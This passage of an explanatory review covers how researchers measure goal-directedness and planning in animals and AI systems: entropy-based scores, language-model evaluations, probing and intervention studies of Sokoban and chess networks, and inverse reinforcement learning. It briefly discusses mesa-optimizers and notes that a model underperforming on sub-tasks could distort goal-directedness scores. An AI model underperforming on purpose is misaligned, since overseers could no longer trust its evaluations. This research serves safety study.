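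The speed of the change is more informative. Psychologists use it in devaluation tests, in which they make a reward less attractive and see whether the animal stops working for it. For example, they might let a rat eat its fill of one food, then test whether it still presses the lever that used to deliver that food but now delivers nothing. A rat that considers the outcome should press less from the start, while one that presses out of habit should carry on for a while because it has not yet learned that pressing has become less worthwhile.

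Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, but only under strong assumptions. Researchers must be able to change every relevant part of the environment, and the system must be aware of each change and always respond with the best possible policy. Real animals don't always find the best policy. For example, some bees accepted an 18% detour so that they could reach the rich flower first, and none of them discovered that they could fly their old circuit backward instead.

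### Scoring how well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A system is goal-directed toward some utility (a number for how good each outcome is) to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to maximize that utility.

To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, they consider agents at every level of competence. For a single choice, such an agent takes action *d* in situation *s* with probability

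$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}},$$

where E[U | d, s] is the utility it can expect from that action. Mailly and colleagues use the same kind of formula for a bee choosing its next flower, and β again sets how reliably the agent takes the best action. Among all policies that achieve a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does.

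The score is how much better the best of these agents predicts the system's real policy π than random guessing among the *n* available actions does:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's actual choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

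We can read the score as an amount of evidence. The first mouse's evidence totals about 3.9 over 20 separate choices, so its behavior is roughly 47 times as probable for a cheese-seeker of its ability as for a mouse choosing at random. The maximum score rises with the number of choices and options, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

If we don't know what the system wants, we can calculate the score for many possible utilities and take the highest. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. They made the goal larger and calculated the scores of the best policy each time:

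| Squares in the goal | Score for the reward the policy maximizes | Highest score found for any utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The policies were perfect in all four cases, but reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness because more policies can do it. The right-hand column stays high because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so their behavior fit a utility that rewards only those squares. The highest score for any utility should be at least as high as the score for the true reward. It is lower in the first row because the search over utilities isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

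The score can fall sharply when an agent makes mistakes. A policy that moved at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the reward it was pursuing, but 26.1 for another utility that the search found. This is probably because the formula assumes that an agent avoids its worst mistakes, whereas this policy was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

MEG is a function of the policy, so any two systems that choose the same actions with the same probabilities get the same score, even if one plans and the other follows a heuristic. MacDermott and colleagues do not intend MEG to separate the two, since they follow Dennett in asking only whether a goal predicts the behavior. They acknowledged that studying a network's internal workings could have advantages, but considered behavioral methods more practical at the time.

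Even changing the rules of tic-tac-toe would not help unless we adjusted the score, because MEG counts minimizing a utility as just as goal-directed as maximizing it. Reversing the rules swaps wins and losses, so against the same opponent the program with the table would get the same score as before, although it would now be losing. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a simple fix is to make the score negative for any system that does worse than random.

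The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. If we count a system's own actions as outcomes, any system that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed toward them. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. But a system will get a misleadingly low score if it is pursuing an outcome we left out. And if two outcomes always go together, as light levels and safety may for plankton in a lake, the score won't show which one the system is pursuing.

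MacDermott and colleagues consider their measure an improvement on that of Kenton and colleagues because it is easier to calculate and measures goal-directedness by degree. They add that the earlier method can give different answers for the same mouse, depending on whether the researcher labels certain variables as part of the environment's workings. But they concede that the earlier method, by examining how a system responds to changes, may distinguish a true goal from one that merely fits the behavior seen so far.

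### Ability and effort

A student may fail an exam because the questions were too hard or because of not trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures mix up these two things. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If R is the average result the model achieves, R<sub>0</sub> the result of acting at random, and R<sub>c</sub> the best result possible with the model's capabilities, then

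$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}.$$

For example, suppose acting at random earns 2 points, and a model that could earn 10 earns 6. Its goal-directedness is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. A weaker model that also earns 6 points, the most it could earn, scores 1.

The hard part is finding out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that they could split into parts, tested the model on each part separately, and simulated how well it would do if it performed as well on every part of the full task. All the tasks involved stacking three to five blocks in a simulated world:

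- In the information-gathering task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy.
- In the cognitive-effort task, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible.
- In the planning task, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced by random ones and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.
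- The combined task was the same, except that it had to measure the blocks first.

The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on the information-gathering or combined task, although the shortfalls for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

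In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. Three of its measurements were between 9.6 and 10.3 centimeters. A single measurement of a block that size is typically off by about a centimeter, so these measurements could not establish which of the three blocks was tallest. Averaging four measurements of each block would have halved the error.

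The results reflected more than ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given set of towers when that was all it had to do, but it did no better than other models on the full planning task, which lowered its goal-directedness score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the information-gathering task, but they were still well below what it could have achieved.

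These models are now well behind the best ones, so the scores are out of date. The method also relies on models doing their best on the separate parts. A model that was careless on those parts too would seem less capable and therefore more goal-directed. A model may also skip measurements because its training rewarded short answers, in which case it could be pursuing a different goal effectively. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

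This measure isn't meant to detect planning either. A model that always measured every block ten times might score very well on the information-gathering task. But the measure does address a question about the vervets on the Z-shaped layout. Teichroeb and Smeltzer suggested that most of the monkeys could plan but usually avoided the effort. Testing this would require separate evidence of what each monkey could do, the kind Everitt and colleagues tried to get for language models.

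### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a system fits the model the researcher chose to describe it.

Some of their arguments concern unusual cases. For example, if the maze has no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese gets a MEG score of 0, the same as one wandering at random. This isn't a serious problem. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means a lack of evidence, not necessarily a lack of goals, and we could test the same mouse in a maze that has cheese.

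A stronger argument is that goals can always be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can distinguish some of these possibilities by changing the situation, for example by replacing the cheese with other food, but more than one will always fit everything we have seen. Mathematical proofs about inferring goals from behavior support this conclusion.

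Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that these measures work best for a single agent. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese, and one moves away from it. It may have a poor sense of smell or be trying to mislead its rival. To tell which, we have to consider what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a practical limit on measuring goal-directedness in AI systems that interact with people and each other, but it does not show that those systems lack it.

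Defenders can reply that a measurement may depend on a choice of model and still be objective once we have made that choice. Two researchers who agree on the utility, the outcomes and the environment will calculate the same MEG score for the same policy. Dennett similarly held that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" even though we can discern it only by adopting a particular predictive strategy. Biologists also make such a choice when they specify in advance the currency an animal is supposed to maximize. They cannot test whether an ant is optimizing some unspecified quantity, but Nonacs and Dill showed that their ants were not simply maximizing energy.

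The two sides disagree less than the title of the 2025 paper suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers make the assumptions behind them clear, and they do not consider the measures fundamentally misguided. Their objection counts against giving a network a single goal-directedness score without saying which goals and situations it covers.

They recommend putting AI agents in realistic simulations and watching how goal-directed behavior develops. This would help researchers find dangerous behavior, though they admit that people may use AI in ways the simulations don't cover. The simulations would not show whether an agent was planning, since an agent that plans and one that follows a good heuristic could behave the same way in every situation tested.

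Rajcic and Søgaard are also skeptical about looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, but this was only one method. Other researchers have studied what networks compute as they run, and by 2026 they were combining behavioral tests with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity.

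## What was found inside networks that seem to plan?

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues showing that neural networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics and no general method. For example, one rule might favor answers in the 160s when the two numbers are around 70 and 95, and another might favor answers ending in 4 when the numbers end in 8 and 6. Neither rule is enough to add 68 and 96, but together they give the right answer, 164. A network with enough of these rules would pass most tests of addition and so seem to be using a general method.

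Other researchers have found networks that do a different kind of arithmetic with a real algorithm. To tell whether a network uses one, researchers need to look at its internal activity, the numbers it calculates between input and output.

### Reading a network's activity and changing it

A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers adjust the weights until the total predicts something of interest, such as which way a simulated mouse will turn.

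A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information. Suppose a network steers the mouse toward light, and its activity also includes a record of smells that has no effect on where the mouse goes. A probe could learn to read the direction of the cheese from that record. A powerful enough probe might also compute the direction from a description of the maze. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on the raw input or on the activity of an untrained network.

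To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers can change its activity, for example so that the probe reads "cheese on the left" instead of "cheese on the right". A mouse that steers only by light would behave as before.

### Planning in a box-pushing puzzle

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on levels with four boxes by rewarding it for solving them. The network has no built-in planning procedure or model of the rules. It runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its activity over to the next move.

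Guez and colleagues took what they call a "behaviourist approach", judging whether the network plans by what it does. They argue that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively few examples, and do better with more time to think. The network met all of these expectations:

- It solved 99% of levels it had not trained on, compared with 84% for the best of the specialized planning networks they tested.
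- Its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes.
- When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points.
- When the researchers made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty.

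Good heuristics could explain some of this, since a rule for getting a box around a wall may work as well with seven boxes as with four. The benefit from waiting is harder to explain this way, because a simple reflex gives the same answer however long it waits. But the extra runs through the layers might help only because each run mostly combines information from neighboring squares, so information about a distant wall takes several runs to reach the part of the network that uses it.

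Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of the same design. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result guide what it does. They trained some probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and others to predict the agent's own movements. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the layout alone does not explain their accuracy.

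When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and in some examples a longer route replaced one that turned out to be blocked. These examples are only suggestive. The team also made the agent wait five steps at the start of 1,000 games, and as it waited, the predictions matched its later actions more closely. This supports the idea that the network uses the extra time to improve a plan.

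Next they tested whether the network acts on these routes. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the shorter option. The team added patterns from the probes to the network's activity, marking the short way as unused and the start of the long way as used. For comparison, they also added random patterns of similar strength. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved the long way:

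| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe pattern | Agent's path, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The probe patterns clearly worked better than random ones, although the difference was modest for boxes in layer 1. Random patterns also often sent the agent the long way, so some of the successes may have come from disrupting the short route, but disruption cannot explain a 99% success rate. The network also began to benefit from waiting around the point in training when the routes became readable.

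### When readable information has little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They then changed the network's activity to alter what each probe read, and counted how often the agent's behavior changed to match:

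| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | Interventions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86 | 49% |
| Direction of the agent's next step from each square | 72 | 7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54 | 4.6% |

The F1 score falls if the probe misses cases or gives false alarms. The box probe's success rate rises to 82.5% if success means getting the agent to push the box in at least one new direction. This is a fairer test, because interventions often fail when the push would trap the box.

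The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but changing the activations it read hardly ever changed which box the agent moved. Researchers who had only trained the probe might have concluded that the network first chooses a box and then plans a route for it.

The network may still use the information even when an intervention fails, because some of these probes may have combined numbers the network uses with others that are only correlated with them. Later work on the same network found a more direct way to change the agent's planned steps, which raised the success rate from 21% to 53% on the fairer test.

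Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. These circles seem to give it time to plan, so a researcher who looked only at path length would misread them as mistakes. Most occur in the first few steps of a level, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves faster during circles than at other times. When the team made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The team also replaced individual circles with an equal number of idle steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least the next 30 steps.

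Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to compute, so the apparently inefficient path is evidence for planning here. This would be hard to recognize without the interventions, because a stuck agent might walk in circles too.

### Does the Sokoban network search?

A network can have a plan without having compared it with others. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that this is true of the Sokoban network. They could not find a number representing the value of each plan, and the levels on which waiting helped the network were not the ones on which a standard search program had to examine more positions.

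A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the same network in more detail and reached a different conclusion. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, which form 32 grids, called channels, laid over the board. They found that many channels stand for a direction. For example, a high number on one square of a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right when the box reaches that square. They could therefore read the plan from the channels without a probe.

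They then traced how the network builds a route:

1. It marks the squares next to boxes and targets as possible parts of a route.
2. It extends these pieces a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It prefers straight lines and turns mainly when it cannot go straight on.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
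4. If two routes lead in different directions from the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

Several interventions support this account. The network solved 58% fewer levels when the team erased the information that 59 route-related channels had carried over from earlier steps. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number by only 10.5%. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the team cut the connections through which they weaken each other. Making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong enabled the network, which had trained on boards 10 squares wide, to solve a level 40 squares wide.

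Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimizer. To count as one, the network must both search and have an internal objective. The evidence that it searches is strong. It builds alternative routes, rejects some because they would run into obstacles, and settles on one, often before the agent has moved a box.

The evidence for an internal objective is weaker. Training penalized every step, but the route channels do not represent route length. The network usually picks a shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, which gives it a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network does represent where the targets are and which moves are blocked, so it has part of an objective, but its preference for short routes comes from how it searches.

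Guez and colleagues were therefore right that the network had learned to plan. Their behavioral tests could not have shown that it plans routes from both ends or that it never measures their length.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess programs normally examine thousands of positions before each move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ruoss and colleagues trained a network in 2024 that arguably comes close to grandmaster level without such a search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer network, from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, that reaches grandmaster level, also without search.

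A network that plays this well might be looking ahead internally, or it might recognize good moves from the pattern of pieces. To find out which, Jenner and colleagues studied an earlier Leela network about as strong as the one Ruoss and colleagues built. They switched off Leela's usual search program and examined what the network does in a single run through its 15 layers.

The researchers chose chess puzzles in which one move is clearly best. They kept only those that Leela solved and a weaker network could not, leaving about 22,500 of the original 900,000. In one, Leela sacrifices a knight, the opponent captures it with a pawn, and Leela's rook then gives checkmate. The knight move looks bad unless the player considers the rook move that follows.

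The team used an intervention called activation patching. They changed the board slightly, for instance by adding a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then ran Leela on the original board while copying in the activity for a single square from the altered board. If this made Leela less likely to choose the right move, the activity on that square must have mattered to its choice.

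The square where Leela's *next* move would end, such as the rook's square in the example, was unusually important. Patching it in one of the later layers typically reduced the odds of the right move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching even the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved in the altered position or in Leela's first two moves would typically have lowered it only to 37%.

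They also found a connection that often carries information from the square of Leela's next move back to the square of its current one. They cut this connection by setting to zero one of about 1.5 million numbers that control how squares exchange information. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the odds by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted Leela's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained network.

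Together, these results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles. Surprisingly, the square of the opponent's reply mattered much less. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the reply is usually obvious. They also say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, which a full search would require. The puzzles are also unusual, because the team chose ones that are hard to solve without looking ahead.

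Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found evidence that the same network does consider alternative sequences of moves. It could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, but the way it looked ahead varied greatly between positions.

### A right answer that the network discards

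Sandmann and colleagues show that when Leela misses a checkmate in two moves, it may still have looked ahead. They passed the activity after each layer straight to the part of the network that chooses a move, which shows what Leela would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, Leela had the right move in an earlier layer and then changed to a wrong one.

They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used on puzzles Leela solves. The results were similar, though some effects were smaller. The square of the next correct move still mattered, and a probe could still predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. So Leela was looking ahead along the winning line even though it then played a different move.

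Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favor safe play. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. To test their suspicion, they shifted the activity in one of the last layers to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela's moves. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This shows that a preference for safety can make Leela miss winning moves. It is less clear that the intervention always works by letting through what Leela found by looking ahead. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let Leela solve 34.4% of those it had not solved at *any* layer. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a bolder player will do better at them even without looking further ahead. The change also made Leela fail 129 puzzles in the general set that it had previously solved, although it newly solved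 519.

Leela's training examples don't seem to have favored the wrong moves. Sandmann and colleagues took the search that generates these examples and ran it on the forgotten puzzles, where it put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move. They suggest that Leela learned a preference for safety that works in most games and applied it to positions where it fails. Biologists offer a similar explanation when animals in an experiment follow a rule that generally works well but doesn't suit that experiment.

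### Foraging agents studied like animals

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) applied methods from animal research to artificial agents in a simulated world called ForageWorld. The world is a grid 96 squares wide, but an agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, avoid predators, and sleep when tired. The cows are limited, so the agent must leave a patch once it has eaten the cows there, and may come back later. Each game has a new layout.

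An agent earns 0.5 points per step when its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and loses 0.2 points for each one that falls below. The main agents used a network with a memory of 512 numbers. Like the Sokoban agents, they had no built-in planner.

The agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, much as searching ants and bees do, then returned directly to patches they had found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices among known patches, measured 50 steps before an agent ate. The agents preferred patches where they had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often. They also preferred patches they had visited recently, but closeness to water made no clear difference.

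This supports the idea that the agents remember patches and respond to what happened there. Agents without the memory also performed much worse. But an agent could choose this way by looking only one step ahead, as Janson's wild capuchins could.

To look for longer-term plans, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained probes to predict agents' future positions from the agents' memory. The probes did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. The researchers describe this as evidence of planning, but it is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. Their measure of chance was based on how far an agent moves on average, so the probes could beat it by reading the agent's current position. An agent at the eastern edge, for example, can go west but not farther east. A better test would compare the probes with a prediction based on the agent's current position and direction of travel.

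The training makes this a particular concern, because the researchers had added a second task in which the network had to report its own position. Without that task, the probes did no better than chance, even for past positions, and the agents did worse in large worlds, though not in small ones. The drop in performance suggests that knowing their position helped the agents get around, but it does not show whether they used this knowledge to compare future routes.

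Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely mainly on reading the agents' activity and retraining them under different conditions. A more direct test would be to change the position stored in a trained agent's memory. If the agent then headed for where a remembered patch would be if the false position were correct, we could conclude that it uses the stored position to navigate. We would need more, such as evidence of competing routes, to conclude that it plans.

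### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small language model from OpenAI. They gave it a complete text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

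The model made fewer good moves in larger grids and ones with more walls. The team also reflected the grids, rotated them, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes don't affect the difficulty because the shortest path stays the same length. The model did about equally well on the original and changed grids, so it was not relying on a habit such as always heading for the top right corner.

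Adding a key to the grid revealed a weakness. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But when there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key, though at most half of the possible moves in an open grid would do so. In another test, with two equally short paths, the model took the one with a useless key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. Without these tests, the model would have seemed to be pursuing only the goal in its instructions.

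The team then looked for a map of the grid inside the model. Before the model began to reason in text, a probe could identify the contents of about 70 to 75% of the squares. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but it was poor at finding walls. In one comparison, a simpler linear probe got only 39% of the squares right, while the more powerful probe got 76%, so it is important to check how much of the map the more powerful probe computed rather than read from the model.

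Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to this internal map. The model might have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map of where things were. But some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four directions are often equally good. The real grid also accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the internal map did, at 87% compared with 82.5%.

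Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal gave a better fit, but it also makes the test easier to pass, because a move only has to be right for some of the possibilities. Repeating the test with the same number of randomly chosen positions nearby could show whether the improvement means anything.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activity. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing. But a probe could easily beat random guessing even if the model hasn't planned a path. If the activity contains the rough positions of the agent and the goal, the probe could learn to predict a straight path between them.

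Reasoning also seemed to change what the probes could decode. The accuracy of the internal map fell from 75% to 60%, and longer sequences of moves became harder to predict, while the next move became easier. Arghal and colleagues think the model may shift from representing the whole grid to focusing on its next action. It could also be doing part of its planning in the text it writes, and probing its activity only at the beginning and end would miss those intermediate steps.

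The interventions left open whether the model uses the map the probes found. Changing the activity in one layer, at the places in the text where the probes had read it, did not affect the model's choices. They changed only when the team replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing everything the model has calculated about the grid is much like showing it a different grid. A more informative test would move only the goal on the internal map and check whether the model heads for the new location.

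## Can behavior alone settle what is going on inside?

Looking inside a network takes a lot of work and can still leave us unsure how it chooses its actions. There are well-known arguments that no number of behavioral tests can settle the question either. Some are about what a system is trying to achieve, and others are about whether it reasons at all. The arguments are valid, but they rule out less than they seem to, because researchers usually know something besides the behavior, such as how big the network is.

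### Every behavior is optimal for some goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out from a system's behavior what reward it is pursuing. A reward is a number for how good each situation is. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many different rewards can make the same behavior optimal. A constant reward makes any behavior optimal. For example, if a mouse gets one point per second wherever it is, nothing it does can earn more or less.

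Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the general condition that Ng and Russell proved. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

Here R lists the reward at each place, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. P<sub>π</sub> and P<sub>a</sub> give the chances of moving from each place to every other under the policy and under action *a*. The expression (I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R gives the total value of starting at each place and following the policy. So the condition is that no single change of action leads somewhere better. If R is constant, every place has the same value, and the left side is always zero.

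The constant reward is a weak explanation, though, because it allows the mouse's behavior without predicting it. If a mouse with nothing to gain chose at random at ten junctions with two branches each, it would match a cheese-seeking mouse's choices in only one of 1,024 runs on average. But an indifferent mouse may not choose at random. Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may do anything, including behave exactly like one with a goal, so no series of experiments can strictly rule out a constant reward.

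Other rivals are more plausible, and new experiments can tell them apart. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a place *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a place *y* that lies on the way. Moving the walls can show which. Suppose the agent can stay at either place and collect that place's reward at every step, and that γ is 0.8. If it chooses *y* when *y* is 4 steps away and *x* is 11, then *y* must be worth at least 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%, as much as *x*. If it chooses *x* when *x* is 10 steps away and *y* is still 4, then *y* can be worth at most 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 26%, as much.

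Amin and Singh prove that a few experiments are enough if the researchers can make any action lead anywhere. With 100 places, they could proceed like this:

1. Pair up the places and let the agent choose within each pair. All the pairs fit in one experiment, so seven rounds find its favorite place.
2. Find its least favorite place the same way, in seven more rounds.
3. At every other place, offer a choice between staying and a gamble between the best and worst places. Adjusting the odds halves the uncertainty each time, so seven more experiments measure every reward to within 1% of the difference between best and worst.

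That makes 21 experiments. The result leaves the scale and the zero point open, but these make no difference to what the agent does.

In practice, researchers have less control. Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could only add or remove walls in a 10 by 10 maze, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each, and the rest were worth nothing. When they used the agent's behavior in only one maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5 points, on average, on the square it got most wrong.

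### A strange goal or a strange way of pursuing it

Those results assume that the agent always makes the best choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by its reward and its "planner", meaning whatever turns the reward into behavior. A planner in this sense need not compare any plans, and it can be as foolish as we like. Suppose a bee flies the shortest route in every layout we try. All of these descriptions fit:

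| What the bee wants | How it turns this into behavior |
|---|---|
| Short routes | It does what achieves its goal best |
| Long routes | It does what achieves its goal worst |
| To make exactly the turns that it makes | It does whatever pays most at this moment |
| Nothing | It makes the same turns whatever it wants |

Testing more layouts won't help, because the descriptions agree on all of them. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point when they distinguish a system's "behavioral objective", the goal its behavior appears to serve, from the objective that a learned optimizer actually uses in its search. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

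The obvious reply is that we should prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, which they write as K. Take the true description of the bee, whatever it is. A short extra program can run it to find out what the bee does, then output a new description in which the bee wants to do exactly that. So

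$$K(\text{new description}) \le K(\text{true description}) + c,$$

where c is the length of the extra program. The description in which the bee is perfectly bad at getting long routes is about as easy to produce, because it takes only two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planner. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot tell us whether the bee wants short routes or long ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true description of a person is probably more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to include the details of our mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To say what people really want, we would have to specify the size of every such bias.

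The proof depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit it to "reasonable" languages, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. They also note that people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. They attribute this to shared assumptions about goals and rationality that people did not learn from observation.

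Researchers need such assumptions too. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most methods assume that behavior is optimal apart from some random error, an assumption that is wrong in most real situations. A researcher using such a method could easily misread the bees that took a detour to the rich flower instead of flying their old circuit backward. The researcher might conclude that the bees enjoyed flying in their usual direction, when they may just have failed to find the better route.

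The four descriptions are equally good for predicting the bee's next route, but the differences between them matter if we try to help the bee. Moving its flowers closer together would not help a bee that wants long routes. The differences would also matter for a network if further training improved its planning without changing its goal.

### A conversation stored in advance

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asks whether intelligent behavior requires any reasoning. He imagines a machine that takes part in an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin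 with everything typed so far.

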